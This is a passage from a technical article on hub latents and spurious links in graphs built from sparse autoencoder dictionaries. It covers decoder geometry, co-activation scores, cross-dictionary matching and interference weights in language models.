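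Sampling reduces the computation further. Schnitzer and colleagues used 30 randomly chosen points to estimate each point's distribution of distances, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of points instead of its square. Accuracy was similar to full mutual proximity, though hubness fell less. *Fast approximate hubness reduction for large high-dimensional data* (Feldbauer, Leodolter and colleagues) presents other approximations whose time and memory also grow linearly. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) describes a free Python package with exact and approximate versions of mutual proximity, local scaling and DisSim Local. The package also calculates the skewness and the Robin Hood score.

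Another shortcut is to choose a short list of candidates using the original similarities and correct only those candidates' scores. In the image searches, reranking 25 candidates with separate reference queries was never more than 0.4 percentage points worse than the full correction. But reranking cannot recover an antihub that is missing from the short list, so this approach is better suited to finding the best match than to finding neglected latents.

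### Why reducing the dimension often fails

Even if high dimension produces hubs, reducing the number of dimensions with principal component analysis usually fails to remove them. If the method keeps at least as many dimensions as the data really vary in, it preserves the distances almost exactly, so the neighbour lists barely change. Keeping fewer dimensions weakens the hubs but discards real differences between points. Feldbauer and Flexer conclude that dimensionality reduction methods are unsuitable for removing hubs.

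Isomap and diffusion maps are exceptions because they can reduce hubness without going below the intrinsic dimension. They replace the original distances with ones that follow the shape of the data. Radovanović and colleagues tested these methods but did not check whether the new neighbours were more meaningful.

Hubs can also weaken without any reduction in dimension. Schnitzer and colleagues applied NICDM and mutual proximity to uniform random data, converted the corrected distances back into vectors and estimated their intrinsic dimension. Both corrections reduced hubness without lowering the intrinsic dimension.

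## Measurements on dictionaries of features

Theory suggests that strong nuisance hubs form among decoder directions when the directions share a mean and spread over many dimensions, and when closely related latents do not already fill one another's neighbour lists. The evidence on whether SAE dictionaries meet these conditions is indirect, consisting of similarities, eigenvalues and average numbers of links rather than k-occurrences or their skewness. Links based on co-activation or on matches between dictionaries raise a separate problem, because a latent can have many of them just by firing often.

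### Nearest neighbours and dead latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They used dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The cosines were substantially higher than the value of about 0.08 typical for nearest neighbours among 16,384 random directions in that space, though few were close to 1.

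Close neighbours weaken nuisance hubs by taking their places in neighbour lists, as in the invented dictionary from the theory section. The size of this effect in Gemma Scope depends on how close each feature's ten nearest neighbours are, but Michaud and colleagues measured only the nearest one.

In some of the dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined these in a dictionary of about 262,000 latents and found that all the nearest neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or letters. The researchers have no explanation, but they wonder whether several latents first covered one feature during training and some of them then died.

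A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so it can appear on neighbour lists, and could even be a hub, without contributing to any reconstruction. Two directions with a cosine of 0.97 have similar neighbours, so if a live latent is a hub, any dead near-copy of it probably is too. It therefore makes sense to remove dead latents before building a graph from decoder directions.

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of feature manifolds, which are features that vary continuously, such as position on a circle. In a toy experiment, an SAE covered a circle with dozens of latents, each firing on a short arc. Such a group has many close links but no hub, since no position on an evenly covered circle is central. These groups may be rare in real models. When the points also varied in intensity, as real features tend to, extra latents stopped helping the SAE at about two per dimension.

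### The shared mean

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that activation vectors cluster around a shared mean direction, so a graph that compares them with one another is at risk of nuisance hubs. A graph of latents doesn't necessarily have this problem. Encoder vectors are nearly at right angles to the mean activation. Zhang and Wang explain that an encoder vector within about 40 degrees of the mean would make its latent fire on nearly every input, which the sparsity constraint prevents. Decoder directions have no such restriction, but they don't have to lean towards the mean either, because the constant $b$ in the reconstruction can supply it.

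*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compared each layer's decoder directions with that layer's $b$ and found a group of frequently firing latents aligned with it. The comparison ignored sign, so some of these latents may point against $b$. Those that point along $b$ are likely hubs and those that point against it are likely antihubs, but only if ordinary latents also lean slightly towards $b$.

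Measuring the length of the average decoder direction would help determine whether a dictionary-wide mean causes hubs. In a large dictionary, the square of this length is almost exactly the average cosine between two latents. The length is about 0.2 in the invented dictionary and about 0.008 for 16,384 random directions. A measured length near 0.008 would rule out a dictionary-wide mean as the cause, though clusters could still have their own means. Nearest-neighbour cosines don't determine this length, because latents can have close neighbours whether or not they share a mean.

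### Uneven spread

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly decoder directions are spread. They calculated the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which give the variance along each principal axis. Evenly spread directions would have nearly equal eigenvalues. In Gemma-2-2B, the 100 largest eigenvalues instead fell roughly as a power law, $i^{-0.47}$ in layer 12 and $i^{-0.25}$ in layers 0 and 24, where $i$ is the eigenvalue's rank.

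A common way to turn a list of eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ into an effective number of dimensions is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which equals the full number when all eigenvalues are the same. If the 100 eigenvalues followed the fitted laws exactly, this would be about 71 in layer 12 and 93 in layers 0 and 24. The directions are thus spread unevenly but over many dimensions, and 20 were already enough for clear hubs in the simulations of random points. However, this measure overlooks clusters, within which the directions may vary in far fewer dimensions.

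The covariance matrix is computed after subtracting the mean, so its eigenvalues cannot reveal a shared mean. They suggest another way for hubs to form. Once the mean is removed, the similarities between a latent $h$ and the others average zero, but their variance is $h^\top \Sigma h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. If a latent lies along a high-variance axis, its similarities are more spread out, so more of them are very high.

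Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, their similarities are roughly normal, and an ordinary latent makes another latent's top-ten list when the similarity between them is at least 3.23 standard deviations above average. The ordinary latent then appears on about 10 lists. A latent whose similarities have the same mean but a standard deviation 1.2 times as large appears on about 60 lists, and at 1.5 times it appears on about 260. Centring would not remove this kind of hub, since its advantage doesn't come from the mean.

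A high-variance axis can have a simple meaning. Li and colleagues found that the first principal component of Gemma-2-2B's activations in layer 0 mostly tracks word length. This obscured relations such as the one between countries and their capitals, where their example included "Switzerland", a much longer word than the others. The relations became much clearer after they projected out such distracting dimensions. A hub along a word-length axis would have its links because of a real property of the text, but probably not one that an auditor cares about.

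### Near-duplicate directions

Zhang and Wang came closer to counting each latent's links. Across more than 600 SAEs, they linked two latents if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7, leaving out latents that never fired in their sample. They also ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. In the median dictionary, latents in the most dominant quarter had, on average, 1.64 times as many links as the average latent (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74).

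A shared mean is an unlikely cause of these links, because two latents with nothing else in common would each need a cosine of about 0.84 with the mean direction to reach a cosine of 0.7 with each other. The links more likely join near-duplicates. The figure of 1.64 is an average over a quarter of the dictionary, so most dominant latents may have slightly more links, or a few may have hundreds.

In at least some dictionaries, the links are very concentrated. For standard ReLU SAEs, about 20 of the 100 most dominant latents had a near-duplicate in the most dominant quarter, and on average those 100 latents formed 296 linked pairs among themselves. Twenty latents can form at most 190 pairs, so some dictionaries must contain much larger groups of nearly parallel latents. Each latent in such a group has many links and could be mistaken for a hub, even though the group mostly repeats one direction.

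Near-duplicate latents do not always fire together. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one for definite articles such as "the" and one for possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but the latents fired 316 and 57 times and fired together 7 times, a Jaccard similarity of 0.019. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active, and the resulting changes in the model's output had a cosine of 0.94. The two latents have nearly the same effect on the output but fire in different contexts, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. A graph of decoder directions would link them, but a co-activation graph would not.

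### How the co-activation score creates hubs

As with Jaccard similarity and sufficiency, the choice of score can decide whether a common latent becomes a hub. Li and colleagues compared five scores, including Jaccard similarity. The overlap coefficient divides the number of times two latents fire together by the count of the rarer one. Simple matching is the share of cases in which both fire or neither does. The phi coefficient is the correlation between two on-off variables:

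$$\phi_{jk} = \frac{p_{jk}-p_j\,p_k}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)\,p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

Here $p_j$ and $p_k$ are the shares of cases in which each latent fires, and $p_{jk}$ is the share in which both do. The following values are calculated for a common latent that fires half the time and rare latents that fire 0.1% of the time:

| Pair | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and rare, independent | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
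| Common and rare, common always on when rare is | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Two rare, independent | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Two rare, together half the time | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The overlap coefficient scores a chance link between a rare latent and a common one as high as a strong relation between two rare latents. In the resulting hub-and-spoke graph, one common latent is linked to thousands of rare ones that have no links among themselves. Simple matching instead links nearly all rare latents to one another, because any two of them are usually off at the same time.

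Jaccard similarity and phi avoid these false links but miss some real ones. In the second row, the common latent fires every time the rare one does, yet both scores are close to zero. A graph built with either score will rarely show a very common latent as a hub, whether or not the latent matters.

The length of text in which two latents count as firing together also affects the results. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens would appear in 92% of these blocks. Real latents tend to fire in bursts, so the actual share is lower, but longer blocks still make moderately common latents look very common.

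Li and colleagues tested whether latents that fire together also have similar decoder directions. They recorded 16,384 latents on 50,000 documents and grouped them by co-activation alone. One group was most active on code and mathematics. The groups matched clusters of decoder directions better than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. Of the five co-activation scores, phi gave the closest match. At this coarse scale, decoder geometry reflects content. The result doesn't validate individual hubs, because a few nuisance hubs among so many latents would hardly affect the agreement between large groups.

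### Dense latents

Dense latents are the most likely to become co-activation hubs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* defines them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and its figures imply that only about 105 of the 16,384 latents for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B are dense. If they were only a by-product of SAE training, an auditor could learn nothing about the model from their co-activation links.

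To test this, the researchers took a TopK SAE trained on layer 25, zeroed out the subspace of the model's activations spanned by its dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents appeared again. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off early in training and did not fall afterwards.

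The experiment is good evidence that dense latents come from the activations and not from an accident of SAE training. One weakness is that the control matched the number of latents but not necessarily the variance they explain. Dense latents probably explain more variance, so removing them may change the activations more. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the subspace.

Dense latents mostly come in antipodal pairs, whose members point in nearly opposite directions. The study scored each latent $i$ by

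$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

where $e$ and $d$ are encoder vectors and decoder directions. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked that the high scores came from opposite ones. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 small as well as Gemma-2-2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. (A JumpReLU latent fires only above a learned threshold.)

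An SAE needs pairs of latents with opposite decoder directions because its activations cannot be negative, so one latent can describe movement in only one direction along a line. The two latents in a pair seldom fire together, since an input that activates one encoder usually suppresses the other. A graph built from either decoder similarity or co-activation can therefore show two unconnected hubs where the model has a single quantity.

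The researchers sorted dense latents into six kinds:

| Kind | Where | What the latents track |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Mostly early layers | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Middle layers | Whichever topic is current in the text |
| Nullspace | Last layers | Directions with little direct effect on the predicted token |
| Alphabet | Final layer | First letter of the next token |
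| Meaningful-word | Early layers | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal component | Across layers | The direction in which activations vary most |

The evidence is causal for two of these kinds. Nullspace latents lie in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Removing one pair still changed the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures their uncertainty. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze the scaling factor of the final normalization step, which divides an activation vector by its size. This suggests that the model adjusts its confidence by making the vector longer or shorter along these directions.

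Context-binding latents have no fixed topic. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent in the pair, the continuation often moved to that latent's topic. They used a language model to classify which latent's topic each continuation matched. The result was inconclusive in 4% of cases when the language model's examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. A description of such a hub based on examples from many documents would probably be vague or misleading.

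These results support treating many dense latents as meaningful hubs, but the six kinds cover less than half of all dense latents. Some of the others may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. Zhang and Wang also found that dominant latents are slightly harder to explain. They gave a language model only a written explanation of a latent and had it rank three examples by the latent's activation. The ranking was correct in 61.8% of cases for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. For JumpReLU dictionaries, the type in Gemma Scope, the difference was not significant.

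### Matching between dictionaries

A hub can also form when researchers match latents between two models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two models and paired each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most. This matching is many-to-one, so several latents can share a partner. They then measured whether the decoder directions of the paired latents were arranged similarly in the two dictionaries. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds the main directions in which the two sets of paired vectors vary together and averages the correlations.

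Removing pairs that shared a latent with another pair raised the similarity scores slightly. Removing pairs whose latents fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding raised them considerably. About 20% of the pairs usually remained after both filters. For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was then 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs.

The small share of surviving pairs could arise without hubs. If each latent were matched at random to a partner in a dictionary of the same size, only 37% would have a partner that no other latent shared. Dropping all pairs with shared partners would then remove 63% of the pairs before the punctuation filter removed any.

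In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules on the same Gemma models. For one-to-one matching, they repeatedly paired the two most correlated latents that were still unmatched. Their second measure, RSA, compares the distances between latents within each dictionary.

| Matching rule | Highest SVCCA | Highest RSA |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.73 | 0.22 |
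| Many-to-one | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Random pairs had an average SVCCA of at most 0.034, and the middle layers were the most similar under both rules. Shared partners therefore do not create the similarity between the models, and seem to lower it slightly. These scores do not measure how unevenly the links are distributed. A partner shared by two latents and one shared by 200 both count as many-to-one, but the difference would affect an auditor who follows the links much more than it affects SVCCA.

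### Optimal transport

One-to-one matching removes hubs by force, but it cannot represent a feature that one dictionary captures with a single latent and another splits among several. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which lets a latent divide its link among several partners while limiting how much each partner can receive. Every latent gets a weight equal to its share of the activation energy:

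$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}{\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^2]}$$

With $b_k$ as the corresponding weights in the second dictionary, a transport plan is a table of nonnegative numbers $P_{jk}$ that satisfies

$$\sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k$$

The first condition makes each latent send out exactly its own weight, and the second makes each latent in the other dictionary receive exactly its own weight. Among the plans that meet both conditions, the method is designed to find one that sends weight between latents with similar activations. It adds a penalty that spreads the weight more smoothly and computes the plan with Sinkhorn's algorithm.

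The second condition limits hubs. Suppose 1,000 latents, each with 0.05% of the energy, all have the same closest counterpart, which has 0.1%. Many-to-one matching gives that counterpart 1,000 links. In a transport plan, it can receive only 0.1%, as much as two of those latents send out, so the rest of their energy has to go elsewhere.

For example, two dictionaries trained from different starting points on a small story-writing model each have a latent that responds to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the first latent sends 98.8% of its weight to the second, but this is only 54.8% of the weight the second receives, because the second has 1.8 times as much energy.

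Because the limits rise with energy, a dense latent with strong activations can still be the counterpart of many weak ones. The method therefore removes only the hubs that have more links than their energy allows. Tying links to energy is more reasonable for latents than assuming equal popularity, but energy is not the same as importance. An audit may be looking for a rare latent with little energy, and the limit would restrict that latent's links too.

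The plan's matches between latents can also change with the evaluation text, even when the dictionaries stay the same. For five dictionaries trained on the same data, the average mismatch was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. About two thirds of the difference came from changes in the latents' energies and the rest from changes in which latents fired together. The gap did not appear consistently in other models.

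### When direction, co-activation and effect disagree

Decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, as Suvorikova and colleagues proved. They also relate both measures to causal similarity, which compares how the output changes when a researcher removes each latent on the same inputs. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map $J$, then

$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

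where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is the activation similarity. Causal similarity can therefore never exceed activation similarity, however alike the two directions are.

The directions of Zhang and Wang's two latents for articles and possessives have nearly the same effect on the model, but the latents rarely fire together. If their activations are of similar size, their activation similarity is about 0.05, so the linear formula caps their causal similarity at about 0.05 too. A low causal similarity between a hub and its decoder neighbours doesn't prove that the links are geometric accidents, because the latents may have the same effect on different inputs.

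The disagreement also appears when researchers compare whole dictionaries. Lan and colleagues note that a set of feature pairs can have a fairly high average activation correlation, such as 0.6, but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

### SAEs trained on random models

Random directions are a weak null model, because any structure in a dictionary, including structure from the SAE or the text, makes it differ from them. A stricter null model is a dictionary trained in the usual way on a language model with random weights. This dictionary reflects the architecture, the text and the SAE's training, but not what the language model learned.

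Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-70M whose weights were all random except its input token vectors. On average, these SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for SAEs trained the same way on the real model. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has captured learned computation.

A readable latent isn't sure evidence that the model has learned something, either. Lan and colleagues summarize research by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), who found that latents from randomly initialized models can be about as interpretable as those from trained ones. The latents from random models tend to respond to particular tokens, so a latent for the comma could be common, readable and active alongside many other latents even in an untrained model. SAEs on the middle and later layers of trained models also find more abstract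 features.

Lan and colleagues used the randomized model as a baseline for similarity between dictionaries, and the same baseline would also work for hubs. If the k-occurrences of decoder directions were equally skewed in the randomized and real models, the skewness would not be evidence of anything the real model had learned. Much greater skewness in the real model would probably be due to learning, but it would not show whether a particular hub affects the model's behaviour.

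## Spurious weights between features

Virtual weights come closer to showing influence between features than decoder directions or co-activation. But a model with more features than dimensions must have some virtual weights that serve no purpose, so a graph built from these weights contains false links even if every latent captures a real feature. Whether the false links also produce hubs depends on how they are distributed across the latents.

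### How one latent acts on another

A virtual weight is the inner product of one latent's decoder direction $d_s$ and a later latent's encoder vector $e_t$. Multiplying it by the first latent's activation $h_s$ gives the direct contribution of latent $s$ to the input of latent $t$:

$$h_s \,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this split to separate $h_s$, which depends on the text, from the virtual weight $d_s\cdot e_t$, which does not. The split works for transcoders because they replace the MLP layers. With SAEs, an MLP layer between the two latents would make the strength of the connection depend on the text.

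The same product gives a token's weight when the token's input vector replaces $d_s$. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest weights included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could infer from the weights alone that the latent responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

A virtual weight covers only the direct path at a single token. It leaves out effects that attention heads carry to later tokens and effects that pass through other latents.

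### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to copy three features from one layer to a later one through a residual stream with two dimensions. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=(-0.50,\,0.87),\quad d_3=(-0.50,\,-0.87)$$

If each encoder vector equals the matching decoder direction, the three intended weights are 1 and all the others are −0.5. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three later latents receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Latents cannot have negative activations, so the second and third stay off and the first copies feature 1 exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the inputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are copied at half strength. The unwanted weights therefore distort the copies only when features occur together. If that is rare, training creates little pressure to remove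 them.

A less even arrangement, with directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, also has unwanted weights, but they fall differently:

| Arrangement | Weight 1–2 | Weight 1–3 | Weight 2–3 | Unwanted links per latent (size above 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 degrees apart | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 0, 45 and 90 degrees | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1, 2, 1 |

Every latent has the same number of false links in the first arrangement, whereas the middle latent is a small hub in the second. Having too few dimensions forces false links in both cases, but it does not determine which latents they connect.

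The total amount of interference has a lower limit. For $n$ vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions, the average squared inner product between different vectors is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{(n-1)\,d}$$

as *Frame Codes for the Block-Erasure Channel* (2024) explains. For three vectors in two dimensions this is 1/4, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves exactly. Separate encoder vectors do not help. If all the intended copying weights equal 1, the same limit follows from the fact that the matrix of virtual weights has a rank of at most $d$.

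The Pythia-70M dictionary has 32,768 latents in 512 dimensions. If the next layer had to copy all the latents, the typical unwanted weight would be at least 0.044, which is small next to an intended weight of 1. But each latent would have 32,767 unwanted weights, and their squares would add up to at least 63 on average.

In an arrangement that reaches the limit, every vector has the same total squared overlap with the rest, so in that sense there are no hubs. The individual overlaps can still differ. *The Distributions of Hilbert Space Frame Vectors and Frame Coefficients* (2015) notes that at most three vectors in a plane can reach the limit with equal overlaps. Four directions at 45-degree steps also reach it, but each has two unwanted weights of size 0.71 and one of zero.

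### A toy model with known answers

In a real model, nobody knows which weights training was "aiming" for. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, therefore trained a small network on a task whose ideal weights they knew. It had to reproduce 100 features after squeezing them through 20 dimensions:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each feature was active 2% of the time. The virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own copy, so 100 of the 10,000 weights are real and the other 9,900 should be zero.

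Olah and colleagues considered two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a learned weight and its ideal value. The second counts a weight as interference if setting it to zero lowers the loss (the error that training reduces) or leaves it unchanged. This definition is more useful outside toy models because it doesn't require knowing the ideal weights.

They also trained the network again from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights were unrelated between runs. Repeating this in a language model would require first matching the latents of the two runs, and hubs cause problems in that matching too.

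In the copying task, real weights are larger than most interference weights. Olah and colleagues then built a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where each output depends on several inputs. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff on size could separate them. In another variant, two groups of features never occurred together, and some weights between the groups were very large and negative. These weights did not increase the model's error, because the target feature should be off whenever the source feature is on.

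Testing the loss for every pair of latents takes too much computation in a large model. Olah and colleagues compared substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's size, its average contribution and how often it contributes. The substitutes looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many real weights they found. The researchers call all these results preliminary.

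### Every virtual weight in a one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applied the loss test to a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and possible next tokens. This gave about 331 million virtual weights.

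They scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that ends at output token $j$,

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[h^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $h$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$. A large weight can be ineffective if its target is never plausible when the source is active. For example, if $h$ is 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, about 1,800 times as much.

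Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researcher removes the weight. For the same kind of weight,

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-hw})\big) + h\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big]$$

where $t$ is the token that really comes next. If $w$ is positive, the first term is the cost of making $j$ more probable, and the second is the benefit in the cases where $j$ is correct.

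The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output token is a clear example of interference. It points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the second term is always zero and the weight can only make predictions worse. It remains because it has little effect, with an effectiveness about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size replaces "utions" at the top with plausible continuations in capitals, including the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

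Large weights are not always spurious. For example, a latent for Chinese text has its largest weights towards a Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Across the model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Effectiveness separates the two better than size does, but only among the most effective weights, which are overwhelmingly helpful. Weights of moderate effectiveness are a mixture.

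A large weight can also mislead when another path cancels its effect. One latent fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Positions also affect the latent through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. Position therefore has little effect on when the latent fires, even though a graph of direct weights would show many strong links from positions.

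Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But removing 70% of all weights must discard many that help slightly, not just interference, because 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights had positive average helpfulness. About 2.4% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the sample's total positive helpfulness. The same share of all weights is roughly 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

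Harmful weights are numerous but weak. In the sample, their total harm was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from helpful ones. An auditor who counts links treats a barely harmful weight the same as a very helpful one, so false links can distort a graph much more than they distort the model.

### Evidence from larger models

A one-layer model has no weights from one transcoder latent to another, so the results of Turner and colleagues concern links that begin or end at a token or position. For links between latents, Ameisen and colleagues examined 1,000 latents in their 18-layer test model and checked whether each connected pair ever fired together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones connected latents that never fired together in that sample. This evidence is only suggestive, because those latents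 might fire together in a larger sample.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, found both spurious and real links to a single latent in Gemma-2-2B. The latent fires on the word "all", but the tokens with the largest weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its strong link from an earlier latent for "all" is real, because the link also appears in an attribution graph for a sentence containing the word.

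Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep a link between latents only if its weight is an outlier, with a cutoff of three standard deviations. If the weights followed a normal distribution, chance would give each latent about 22 positive outliers from a layer of 16,384 latents. The method therefore also checks that the tokens suggested by the links activate the latent. This removes many false links, though it can discard true ones that depend on context.

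Weights can predict a latent's effect well when they form a recognizable pattern. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected SAE latents whose largest weights pointed to closely related output tokens, such as "trust" and "distrust". They removed each latent where it fired most strongly and measured how much the score of its top token changed. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, removing the latent changed this score more than removing another active latent of matched size. Only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma-2 models met the selection rule, so the result does not apply to virtual weights in general.

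### Weighting by co-activation

A weight between two latents that never fire together has no direct effect on an active target. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two latents fire. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average direct contribution of the source, counting only tokens where the target is active:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(h_t>0)\,h_s\big]\;V_{st}$$

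Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more influence to tokens where the target fires strongly, and then divides by the target's average activation:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t\,h_s]}{\mathbb{E}[h_t]}\;V_{st}$$

If every activation is either 0 or 1, TWERA is simply the virtual weight times the share of the target's firings in which the source is also on. ERA multiplies this by how often the target fires, which favours links to common targets. The following invented example has a target that fires on 1% of tokens:

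| Source | Virtual weight | Source on when target fires | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on with the target | 2.0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare and related | 0.5 | 20% | 0.0010 | 0.10 |
| Common and unrelated | 0.3 | 50% | 0.0015 | 0.15 |

Both measures remove the large false link, but they rank the common, unrelated source above the related one. The common source would have the same advantage with every other target, so weighting by co-activation can replace geometric hubs with hubs based on frequency. Effectiveness has a similar bias because it includes the source's average squared activation.

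For a latent that promotes names of games, sorting by TWERA instead of raw weight removed many unrelated connections and left more that were easy to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many tiny virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the measure also ranks some weak connections highly, in addition to removing false ones. It misses inhibition, because if one latent always prevents another from firing, the two never fire together and their TWERA is zero. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that TWERA values depend on the text used to calculate them.

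Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) whether TWERA helps predict what a latent does. They collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike in the usual descriptions, which list the texts that activate a latent and the tokens it promotes. In each group, only one latent altered the model's behaviour on a given prompt when it was changed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely each was to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and guessing would score 0.5 on average.

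| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later latents with the highest TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The later latents helped, but the best score is still closer to guessing than to perfect, and ten groups is a small sample. An example shows why later latents can help. Two latents both seemed to represent green, but one connected mainly to latents for numerical colour codes and the other to latents for colour names. Suppressing the second changed the answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red. Suppressing the first left that answer unchanged but changed the answer to a question about green's numerical code. The test measures whether the highest-ranked links are informative, not whether a latent with many links is important.

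Latents in the same dictionary also interfere with each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure this by multiplying the overlap of two decoder directions by how often and how strongly the latents fire together. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the overlap across the dictionary rose during training, while interference weighted by co-activation fell from its peak. A graph of decoder directions can therefore become denser even while the latents interfere less in practice.

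Some of the remaining overlap is constructive, meaning that two active latents reinforce each other in the reconstruction. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder vectors, pairs that often fired strongly together tended to have similar decoder directions, but each latent's encoder barely responded to the other's decoder direction. Similar decoder directions are therefore weak evidence that one latent would activate another.

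### Training for few connections

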